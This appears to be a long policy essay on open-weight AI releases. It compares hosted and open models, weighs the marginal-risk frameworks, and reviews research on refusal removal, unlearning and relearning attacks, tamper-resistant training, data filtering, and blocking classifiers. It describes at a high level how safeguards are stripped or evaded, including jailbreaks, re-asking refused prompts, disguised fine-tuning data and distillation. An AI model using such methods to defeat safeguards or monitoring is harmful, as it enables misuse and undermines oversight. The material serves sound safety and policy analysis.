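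Critics doubt that this position is as moderate as it sounds. Masnick (2026), on the technology blog Techdirt, argues that Anthropic wants to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes open weights as the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, though it accepts that they also make gatekeeping impossible. A strict enough test could take away that ownership for the most capable models without a formal ban.

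### Hosted models can escape too

Publishing a model's weights is certain to make them available to everyone, whereas a thief who wants a hosted model's weights has to defeat the developer's security and may keep the stolen copy private. Opponents of a stricter test argue that hosting still offers less protection than the test's supporters suppose, because the weights could be stolen and the developer could not recall them. The chance of theft therefore belongs in a hosted model's risk assessment. A company whose security is so weak that theft is likely should face something close to the test for open weights.

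Competitors can also copy some of a hosted model's abilities by distillation, or training another model on its outputs. Distillation has many ordinary uses, and some companies use it to make cheaper versions of their own models (Toner, 2026). Amodei says that large-scale distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the US frontier, but not level with it. If they then publish the resulting weights, no one can withdraw the copied abilities. This narrows the difference between API access and downloadable weights, but copying still takes time and effort, and a developer can look for accounts that are doing it.

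Jailbreaks are the most common way around a hosted model's safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that AISI has jailbroken every leading model it has tested, but that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that using a jailbreak on a hosted model makes it easier to discover and patch, so some attackers may save theirs for a more capable model. A period with few observed attacks on a hosted service is therefore weak evidence that its safeguards work. The developer can still patch a saved jailbreak once someone uses it, but has no comparable way to respond to an attacker who holds the weights.

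### Does worst-case testing exaggerate?

Few real attackers have a million dollars for computing and knowledge of OpenAI's training methods, so testing against such an opponent could block a model that nobody would ever misuse so effectively. One reply is that a single capable group can modify the model and share it with everyone else. This is convincing for the removal of refusals, but weaker for expensive training in a dangerous speciality, because the group that paid for it may not want to share the resulting model.

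Adding a large safety factor *k* to a test that already assumes a highly skilled attacker could count the same problem twice and make the test stricter than the evidence justifies. The two precautions do cover different errors, since the skilled attacker represents what people could do today and *k* allows for better tools later. But a developer that has tested its model against a very strong attacker can reasonably argue for a smaller *k*.

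Some critics think the debate is about the wrong danger. The programmer who blogs as antirez expects the first serious AI accident to happen inside a leading company while it is testing a new model, and considers open weights the mildest of the major risks. Tse and colleagues partly agree, having found no substantial evidence that open release makes a loss of control over AI more likely. The risk of accidents inside companies is a reason to regulate internal testing as well, but it does not show that a published model is safe from misuse.

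The hardest objection to answer comes from a 2025 essay that accepts that the harm could be very large. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* guesses that publishing models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Most of that figure comes from an added chance, somewhat more than 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people by the essay's count. The essay still concludes that publication would probably do more good than harm, because open weights help outside researchers study AI safety and make society more aware of AI's risks. In its view, these benefits reduce the larger danger that humans lose control of AI.

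The estimates on both sides are very uncertain. One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open-weight models and mostly worked with small ones. If so, developers could withhold the most dangerous weights and lose little of the research benefit. The essay says that the case for publication would be much weaker if companies gave outside researchers better access to their hosted models. It does not recommend campaigning for such releases, and it calls it "unilateral and aggressive" for a company to publish a model that may be this dangerous unless an impartial and legitimate third party makes the decision.

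## The case for comparing a release with what is already available

Stopping a developer from publishing a dangerous model protects people only if attackers cannot download an equally dangerous one from someone else. If they can, they will use that one, and blocking the release mainly hurts people who would have used the new model properly. This is the argument for judging a release only by its marginal risk, which means safeguards only have to contain the risk that the new model adds.

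The choice of comparison affects *g*, the gain in an attacker's chance of success in the earlier formula. Suppose an attacker succeeds 1% of the time without AI, 4% of the time with the best open-weight model already on the internet, and 5% of the time with a new one. Then *g* is four percentage points if the new model is compared with no AI, but only one if it is compared with what is already available. If the new model were no better than the old one, *g* would be zero under the second comparison, and the new model would pass however low society set its limit on risk.

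### The first full statement of the view

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) traces the idea to a policy brief that encouraged people to judge open models against closed ones or older technology. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned that advice into a six-step procedure and worked through two examples, with very different results.

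| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Attackers range from lone hackers to states | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Describe the existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping software already make such images |
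| 3. Describe the existing defences | Defenders scan their own software and pay outsiders to report flaws | Online platforms can take down known images |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | People have adapted open models to depict particular victims, with documented harm |
| 5. Ask how easily society can defend itself | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
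| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models that are already out |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low in the first case and considerable in the second. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. A study might show, for instance, that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, without comparing it to what a web search would give. Such a study could still be right about the danger, but it does not show that open models have increased it.

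The cyber example is out of date. In 2026 the research group Epoch AI used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox. An assessor therefore has to repeat the six steps as models improve, as Kapoor and colleagues expected.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The argument assumes that an equal model is already available. For a company at the frontier this is usually false, and the size of its lead determines how much publishing its weights would add to what is already available. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the lead in July 2026 by matching each open model with the closed models that performed about as well and counting the months between their releases. Leading open models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between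 January and September 2025.

AISI gave the model 70 short exercises in skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering, with five attempts at each. It also tested whether the model could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, separately evaluated GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and got similar results.

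| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short exercises | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short exercises | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber abilities | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall abilities | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

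AISI made little effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The simulated network also had no active defenders. AISI warns against applying its results to other fields, so a developer that wants to publish a model with biological skills cannot assume that competing open models are only four months behind.

A gap in months also shows only which older closed model an open one has caught up with, not how much better the newest closed model is, and that difference can be large. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, released a month after GLM-5.2, was still significantly below the most recent closed models. TechInformed reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading US models. K3 was therefore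 a big advance for anyone relying on open weights, but releasing the weights of one of the leading US models would have added much more.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

If another developer is about to publish an equivalent model, publishing early only makes the harm start sooner. Suppose a model's weights would cause expected harm *m* per month for two years, and an equivalent open model would appear after five months. Early publication then adds 5*m* of expected harm, whereas someone applying the time argument for a stricter test would attribute 24*m* to the developer.

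Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, made a bold version of this argument in an October 2026 essay, *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Claude Mythos Preview in April, by which time the hosted model had found thousands of unknown software flaws. He thought cyberattacks would have increased, but that this would have been more like an acceleration than "a step change in risk". His main evidence was GLM-5.3, which he judged to have reached the same level. Its weights had been public for more than a month, with little sign of the disaster that others had predicted.

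Lambert's claim that society could have coped with the release of Mythos's weights in April goes further than the marginal-risk view requires. No downloadable model matched Mythos at the time, so publishing it would have added a great deal to what was already available. GLM-5.3 is also an imperfect test of the claim, because its weights came out after defenders had spent months using Mythos and other closed models to find and fix flaws. If Mythos had been published in April, attackers would have had it before those flaws were fixed. AISI values the gap between open and closed models because it provides time to prepare.

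Later in October, a wave of critical flaws in widely used software became known as "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier essay but was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive overhaul of how the industry maintains its software. The wave does not settle the dispute, because people disclose flaws to get them fixed, and Lambert does not attribute the surge to open models. In November, in *Open-source AI without Jensen* (Lambert, 2026), Lambert still knew of no major hack driven by a popular Chinese open-weight model but expected one eventually.

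### How Thinking Machines judged Inkling

The marginal-risk test suits a developer whose model is behind the frontier. Thinking Machines, a US company, said that its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small were not the most capable available, so its decisions to release them depended mainly on whether they would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed.

Thinking Machines first tested Inkling's knowledge and practical skill in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as other misuse and harmful requests in 17 languages. The results were similar to those of other open-weight models. Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before release. Far.ai tried to bring out dangerous weapons and cyber abilities, Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, and Apollo Research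 looked for behaviour such as scheming and sabotage. The worst-case fine-tuning study came last. Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was "not likely to add material risk".

As well as comparing capability, the company asked whether Inkling might be easier to misuse because it was easy to customise and accepted images and sound as well as text. This is better than comparing test scores alone, since a model can be no more capable than its rivals and still attract more attackers. But the company decided for itself how much added risk would be "material" and gave no figure, so an outsider cannot tell how close Inkling came to failing.

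### What people gain from open weights

People who favor judging a release by its marginal risk usually weigh that risk against the benefits of publishing the weights. One benefit is privacy. Another, Kapoor and colleagues point out, is that researchers can repeat an experiment on the same open model years later, while a company may retire a hosted model at any time. AISI itself needs access to weights for some of its safety research.

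Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on tasks that both models solved every time. The lower price helps a small company check its software for flaws, but it helps an attacker just as much. An open model that only matches the capability of an existing hosted model can therefore still add risk, because attackers can afford many more attempts.

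Another benefit of open weights is that they spread power more widely. Anyone can change an open model, whereas only the developer decides what a hosted model may do. Kapoor and colleagues expect open weights to increase competition among companies that build products on AI, but not among the few suppliers of advanced chips. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that the effort to keep bad actors away from models concentrates power in a few Silicon Valley companies and diverts money from strengthening computer systems against attack.

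The best-known supporter of open weights is Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. In July 2026 he shared an open letter in which 25 companies, including Microsoft and Palantir, said that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). He also said in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) that US companies should be free to use Chinese models. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models. The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026) notes that cheaper models could leave more of the industry's revenue for hardware, and Lambert adds that Nvidia does not want to depend on a few large customers who might design their own chips.

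EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Huang Calls for Support of Open-Source AI Models* reports that Huang told members of the US House of Representatives in December that people should be able to use both open and closed models after rigorous evaluation and with appropriate safety protections. His position is compatible with any of the three views, since he did not say what level of risk the evaluation should allow.

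His strongest argument is about defence. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* argues that closed weights will not stop determined attackers, so defenders should have capable open models too. For example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted by The Next Web considered this overstated. Hugging Face's successful defence also doesn't show that a hosted model would have failed.

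Kapoor and colleagues admit that their framework does not provide a way to weigh these benefits against the risks. A developer that counts only the extra harm from its own model should also count only the extra benefits, not all the benefits of open models in general. If attackers can already download an equal model, so can defenders and researchers, and the new one adds little for them either. It may still be worth publishing, perhaps because it is cheaper to run or because some organisations will not use a Chinese model.

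### What counts as available

A hosted model is only partly available to attackers if its safeguards work. Suppose the best existing model is hosted and would raise an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 5% if it answered everything. If its safeguards and monitoring stop three-quarters of attackers from getting its help, the average chance of success is 2%. Publishing the weights of an equally capable model would raise that average to 5%, although a comparison of capabilities alone would show no difference.

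Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with hosted models but want assessors to check how well the hosted safeguards work. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss compared it with a version of o3 without refusals. That version fairly represented what attackers already had only if they could easily jailbreak the real o3.

The safest comparison is between models as attackers would use them. For an open model, this means removing its refusals and fine-tuning it as thoroughly as the new one. Refusals may not be much of an obstacle even if they are left in place. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking exercises, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

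### Small steps and first movers

Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can add up, which is a serious problem for this test. Suppose an attacker's chance of success starts at 1%, and ten open models come out one after another, each raising it by half a percentage point. A rule that allows increases of up to one point per release would pass all ten, though together they would raise the chance to 6%.

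Defenders of the marginal test can answer that gradual change gives society time to adapt. Better software, law enforcement and DNA screening may offset each small rise in risk before the next, and the framework's fifth step covers this. But someone then has to check that these defences are keeping up, and an assessor who compares each release only with the previous one will not notice if they fall behind.

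The test also gives great influence to whoever publishes first. That developer has to justify the whole increase in risk, but once its weights are out, others can publish equally capable models and truthfully report that they add almost no risk. The least careful company, or one in a country that doesn't regulate releases, can set the baseline for everyone else. Developers of hosted models may contribute to this unintentionally. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.AI had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. If so, two hosted models helped create the open model that developers now use as a baseline for new releases. Z.AI did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

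One remedy is to use a fixed date for the comparison. A regulator could compare every release with what attackers were able to do on, say, 1 January 2025, and allow a rise of no more than two percentage points above that level. In the example, the first four models would pass and the fifth would fail. But if somebody outside the regulator's reach published the fifth model anyway, the rule would still keep others from publishing equivalent models, even though withholding them would no longer protect anyone. Marginal risk was supposed to solve that problem. Moving the date forward would also solve it, but the regulator would then be ignoring all the risk that had built up before the new date.

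Another fix is to cap the total risk that all open releases may add together. This has a similar weakness, and it also leaves open who gets to use the allowance. If early developers use it up, a more careful company that comes later could be unable to publish anything.

These repairs work best against developers who would be first to reach a new level of danger, because withholding their models still makes a difference. A regulator gains little by blocking releases from later developers, but it can use the cumulative figure to decide how much to spend on defences that work whichever model an attacker has.

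### The same argument for hosted models

If attackers can get help from an open model, a hosted model that refuses the same request mostly inconveniences legitimate users. Saxe (2026) therefore argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that developers should make advanced cyber abilities widely available through hosted models, while monitoring for abuse and responding to it quickly. Wilson and Uren likewise argue in *Open weight models make the Mythos debate moot* that nobody can now restrict AI's hacking abilities to well-meaning users, whatever export controls apply to the leading models.

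The export controls on Fable 5 gave critics an example. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* reports that every other model it compared could produce the attack demonstration that had prompted the controls, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest and cheapest model. That is a good reason to doubt that the demonstration revealed a special danger in Fable 5. But the demonstration showed how to exploit a single flaw, so it is weak evidence about finding new flaws or attacking a whole network, where the leading closed models were well ahead of Kimi K3. The baseline argument justifies looser safeguards only for the tasks that open models do equally well.

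Saxe also expects attackers to avoid hosted models because the developers can watch what attackers do and block them. If that is right, hosted access is less dangerous than the models' capabilities suggest, which supports Saxe's case for making it widely available. It also means that an open-weight release gives attackers a capability they could not previously use without being watched or blocked, even when an equally capable hosted model already exists.

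Judging each kind of release against the other can lower the standards for both. A company might relax its hosted model's safeguards because an open model can already do certain tasks. An open-weight developer could then cite the relaxed service as evidence that its slightly stronger model adds little. The hosted company could in turn cite that model to justify relaxing its safeguards further. The total risk could keep rising even if each comparison was accurate when it was made.

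## Which safeguards survive each kind of release

Under any of the three views, an assessor needs to know which safeguards still hinder attackers after a model is released. The table below gives a rough answer for eleven common safeguards. "In force" means an attacker still has to defeat the safeguard. "Weakened" means this kind of release gives attackers an extra way round it. "Removable" means anyone who holds the model can remove or ignore it with little effort.

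| Safeguard | Vetted partners, hosted | Public hosted access | Hosted fine-tuning | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | In force | Weakened | Weakened | Removable |
| Rate limits | In force | Weakened | Weakened | Removable |
| Account bans | In force | Weakened | Weakened | Removable |
| Blocking classifiers | In force | In force | Weakened | Removable |
| Monitoring | In force | In force | Weakened | Removable |
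| Patching and withdrawal | In force | In force | In force | Removable |
| Refusal training | In force | In force | Weakened | Removable |
| Unlearning | In force | In force | Weakened | Removable |
| Tamper-resistant training | In force | In force | Weakened | Removable |
| Filtering of training data | In force | In force | Weakened | Weakened |
| Licence terms | In force | In force | In force | Weakened |

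A safeguard can fail even while it is in place, as jailbreaks of hosted models show. A developer can also relax one, as Anthropic did for the vetted users of Mythos 5.

The safeguards in the first three rows weaken together. A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given time, but a person who can open a second account escapes both the limit and a ban. Rate limits and bans therefore depend on the identity check, and developers often know little about their public users.

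Hosted fine-tuning weakens more of these safeguards because customers can change the model. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that customers can also disguise harmful training examples so that the provider's screening misses them. But the provider still controls the training, so unlike a developer that has published its weights, it can add safety examples to a customer's run or repair the model afterwards.

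Developers sometimes publish a content filter alongside open weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says these filters are trivial to disable, but useful against accidents and unsophisticated users, and useful to companies that build products on the model. Licence terms still somewhat constrain companies with something to lose. Only filtering the training data might still hinder a determined attacker.

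### How easily refusals come off

Refusal training changes when a model answers but leaves most of its knowledge intact, so refusals are easy to remove. Even fine-tuning on harmless material can weaken them by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that it made models more willing to help with harmful requests, with very little loss of ability. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, Casper said that people had deliberately stripped the safeguards from about 7,000 models on Hugging Face.

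What an attacker gains from a stripped model depends on its size. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, the paper that describes Far.ai's toolkit, estimated a model's "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying two scores:

*D* = *a* × *c*

Here *a* is the model's accuracy on the biology questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which are multiple-choice and harmless in themselves but test knowledge related to weapons. *c* is the share of openly harmful biology requests that the model complies with.

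Among the Llama 3 models, accuracy rose from about 55% with 1 billion parameters to about 85% with 405 billion, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, while those with safeguards removed complied with up to 95%. With safeguards on, *D* stayed below 0.05 for every size except 70 billion, which was unusually compliant to begin with. Once the safeguards were removed, *D* grew with size. At 95% compliance, these accuracies would give a *D* of about 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. A developer who tested only the release version would see almost no change between sizes, even though the underlying danger was growing.

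Removing safeguards can make a model less useful to the attacker. One technique lowered accuracy on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though larger models lost less. Another did almost no damage, but the team could not run it on the largest model.

*D* is a rough measure. It combines knowledge shown on harmless questions with willingness shown on harmful ones, so a model could score well and still give bad instructions. WMDP is also easy to game. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The smallest model's 55% may therefore reflect little real knowledge, in which case the difference between small and large models is bigger than it looks.

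### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a trained model. The developer trains the model further on two sets of text, lowering its performance on dangerous material while preserving it on everything else. A related method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity on harmful text while keeping it the same on harmless text.

Researchers test the result with a relearning attack. They retrain the model, often on the kind of material it was supposed to forget, and count the training steps until its score recovers. In each step, the model processes a small batch of examples and the training software adjusts its weights slightly.

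Unlearned abilities can usually be recovered quickly. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a study by Łucki and colleagues in which as few as ten examples, all unrelated to the forgotten subject, restored most of a model's hazardous abilities. Unrelated examples can't have taught the model the subject again, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Łucki and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge and are about as robust as ordinary safety training. The survey also reports that after one common method, a small change to the weights is enough to undo the unlearning.

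Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, retested nine unlearning and tamper-resistance methods on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They counted the training steps needed to raise the model's WMDP biology score above 60%, and repeated the test at five training speeds. At the fastest speed, every method failed after an average of 20 to 66 steps, compared with 10 for the unprotected model. At the slowest, seven of the nine kept the score from passing 60% for the entire test of about 500 steps. A designer who tested only at the slowest speed could therefore report in good faith that a defence was robust, even though it would fail quickly at a faster one.

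Newer methods do better in their designers' own tests. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) reports that relearning from 60 samples brought an ordinary unlearned model back to 63% on WMDP biology. A model with the new protection reached only 36%, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing. But an attack that uses only 60 samples is very small. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which proposes a different defence, warns that developers may put too much trust in unlearning as a complete guarantee of safety.

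### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training rehearses the attack in advance. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), from researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere, describes a recent version called PATCHER. The developer retrains a copy of the model on harmful examples for a few hundred steps and records how far its weights move. If *θ* stands for the original weights and *δ* for the movement, the developer then trains the original to make this quantity as small as possible:

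*L* = *α* · *S*(*θ* + *δ*) + (1 − *α*) · *S*(*θ*)

*S* measures how far a model is from giving the safe answers. The first term covers the model after the rehearsed attack, and the second covers the model as it is. *α* sets the balance between them and was one half in the main experiments. The cycle runs 15 times, with a new *δ* each time.

The designers then attacked a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 2,000 steps, using harmful examples from three collections. They measured how often it complied with a standard set of harmful requests.

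| Source of the attacker's examples | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the rehearsals | 56% | 18% |
| Second collection | 70% | 37% |
| Third collection | 76% | 71% |

PATCHER made little difference with the third collection. A developer can't choose which data an attacker uses, so this result matters more than the impressive one in the first row. The protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew, and the training took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as ordinary safety training. The method may also help protect hosted models somewhat, since it made several kinds of jailbreak less successful.

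In a much broader test, Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering, with 40 settings for each, on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five of the models had published defences built in. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They got every model above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. Preliminary tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, gave similar results.

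One of the five defences, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12. But before any attack, the protected model scored only 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected model. Part of the drop came from not following the requested answer format, but most came from wrong answers.

A carefully tuned defence cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weak attack, which used at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Against a full-strength attack, no tuned defence brought the score below 0.82.

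Casper and colleagues found a similar gap across the wider literature. Designers often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but outside testers have found that even the best methods hold for only several hundred training steps. These figures are closer than they look, because one step can use several examples. At 16 examples a step, 300 steps would use 4,800. Several hundred steps is still a small obstacle, since Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

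There may also be a mathematical limit on some of these defences. Rosati and colleagues built one that barely changed a model's answers but made ordinary retraining wreck the model. They then proved that a knowledgeable attacker can restore normal training by making the model larger. Squaring the strength of the defence only about doubles the extra size needed. The proof applies to a broad class of methods that work by slowing down training, including their own, so lasting protection would probably have to work another way.

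### Leaving the knowledge out

If a model never sees dangerous material during training, an attacker has nothing to uncover and must teach it that material from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each. Some models were trained on unfiltered data, and others on data with most of the text relevant to biological threats removed.

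The filter had two stages. A keyword list cleared more than 90% of the documents, and a small classifier screened the rest for removal. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the keyword list had flagged, about 8% to 9% of the documents. Many of these were harmless, but the team saw no loss of ability on unrelated tests. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about biological threats when they could not compare the answer options side by side.

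The team then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by retraining them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. The filtering withstood this substantially, and for more than ten times as long as the best protections added after training. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' ignorance.

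The protection failed when the missing knowledge was in the prompt. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers when they could read the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no model withstood retraining combined with supplied documents. This matters because many AI systems can now search the web for such documents.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that an attacker who can search for the right paper may not need much help from a model. Casper and colleagues add that human experts search better than novices, so a model with no knowledge of a subject may also be worse at finding the right documents. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this directly in large models.

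The same weakness could be useful in a hosted service, because the provider could train one filtered model and connect it to a library of sensitive biology only for trusted users. With open weights, anyone can supply the documents to the model.

It is hard to say how much protection 10,000 steps provides. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour. Getting good data may be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material could be much harder to assemble. An attacker with as much expertise as a laboratory might manage this, but would also need the model less.

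Rosati and colleagues included a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* in their retest, and it held up much less well. At the fastest training speed, it passed 60% on WMDP biology after about 126 steps, nearly twice as long as the next best method lasted but far short of 10,000. The tests differ, however. O'Brien and colleagues relied on questions chosen to be hard to guess. They had also stopped improving their unfiltered model once it reached about 50% on the standard version of WMDP, so a filtered model that scores 60% has overtaken it, and some of the gain may come from learning how to take the test. The retest is still a good reason not to treat 10,000 steps as a guaranteed minimum.

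Filtering can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trying to preserve the closely related field of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents only reduced performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power.

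Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models got larger, and token filtering was ten times as robust to hostile retraining as a leading unlearning method. Filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, which some researchers had doubted. But 1.8 billion parameters is tiny by current standards, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need much more extensive filtering.

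The main contrary evidence comes from OpenAI's gpt-oss, on which, according to Casper and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues found one form of filtering ineffective. Casper and colleagues suggest that success may depend on how a developer builds the filter. This is difficult to check because developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used to filter it. Some have not yet tried to filter for particular dangers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data from a new language model's training material, but leaves filters for individual harms to the future.

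### Why biology suits filtering better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in only a small share of the training documents. A model can pick up a general tendency, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything, from almost anywhere in the training data, because the tendency doesn't depend on any particular fact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has worked less well for niche scientific topics. The best target for a filter is therefore a subject that a developer can remove entirely and that the model needs for little else. The biology of dangerous pathogens comes fairly close, although removing it makes the model less useful to some legitimate researchers.

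Hacking skill is much harder to filter out. To find a security flaw, a model has to understand how programs work, and it learns this from the same code, manuals and bug reports that make it a good programmer. Removing all of that material would ruin the model for software work. Removing only texts about attacks would leave most of the skill in place, and the model could look up the missing details. Casper and colleagues list how to separate offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question for filtering.

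A developer that wants to publish a model with strong cyber skills therefore has almost no safeguard that will still work once the model is downloaded. For biology, a developer can filter the training data, but it must decide this before training begins, and it may learn only at the end of an expensive training run that the filter did not work.

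## Whether monitoring can replace refusal

Developers cannot count on refusals once other people hold the weights. A developer that hosts the model can, instead of relying on refusals, put a blocking classifier around a model that would otherwise comply, or let it answer and use monitoring to catch misuse afterwards.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 was a serious test of the first approach, because the two systems differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic fitted Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation attempts. It lifted the cyber classifiers for the first users of Mythos 5, partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of important software. It also planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry classifiers but with the cyber ones.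 Anthropic could therefore adjust the protections for each group of users without training another model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes two stages of cyber protection. A probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate AI model trained to recognise misuse. The system combines the two results to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained the separate model mainly on long, multi-step AI agent tasks because these make large-scale abuse possible.

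Opus 4.8, which usually takes over after a block, is much weaker at cyberattacks than Mythos 5. In one test, Mythos 5 without its classifiers turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks in 88% of attempts, and Opus 4.8 did so in 9%. A blocked user may therefore still get some help, but no more than Anthropic was already offering the public.

Mythos 5's high score also suggests that refusal training does little to prevent this kind of misuse, even though the model gave harmless answers to 97% of a broad set of harmful requests. A model for cyberdefenders has to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) when asked, so the public version needs another safeguard to stop it from writing them for everyone. For cyberattacks, Anthropic has therefore largely replaced refusal with blocking, although it keeps refusal training as another layer of defence.

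### Which requests the classifiers block

After the US government lifted the order suspending Fable 5, Anthropic published the four categories its cyber classifiers use. The middle two are "dual use", meaning the same work can help an attacker or a defender.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
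| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block it until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow much of it, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, responding to an attack | Allow it, apart from mistakes |

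Anthropic considers marginal risk in its treatment of software flaws. If many widely available models can find a flaw, Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find it too, so that defenders can fix it. The same request could therefore go from high-risk to low-risk as competing models improve.

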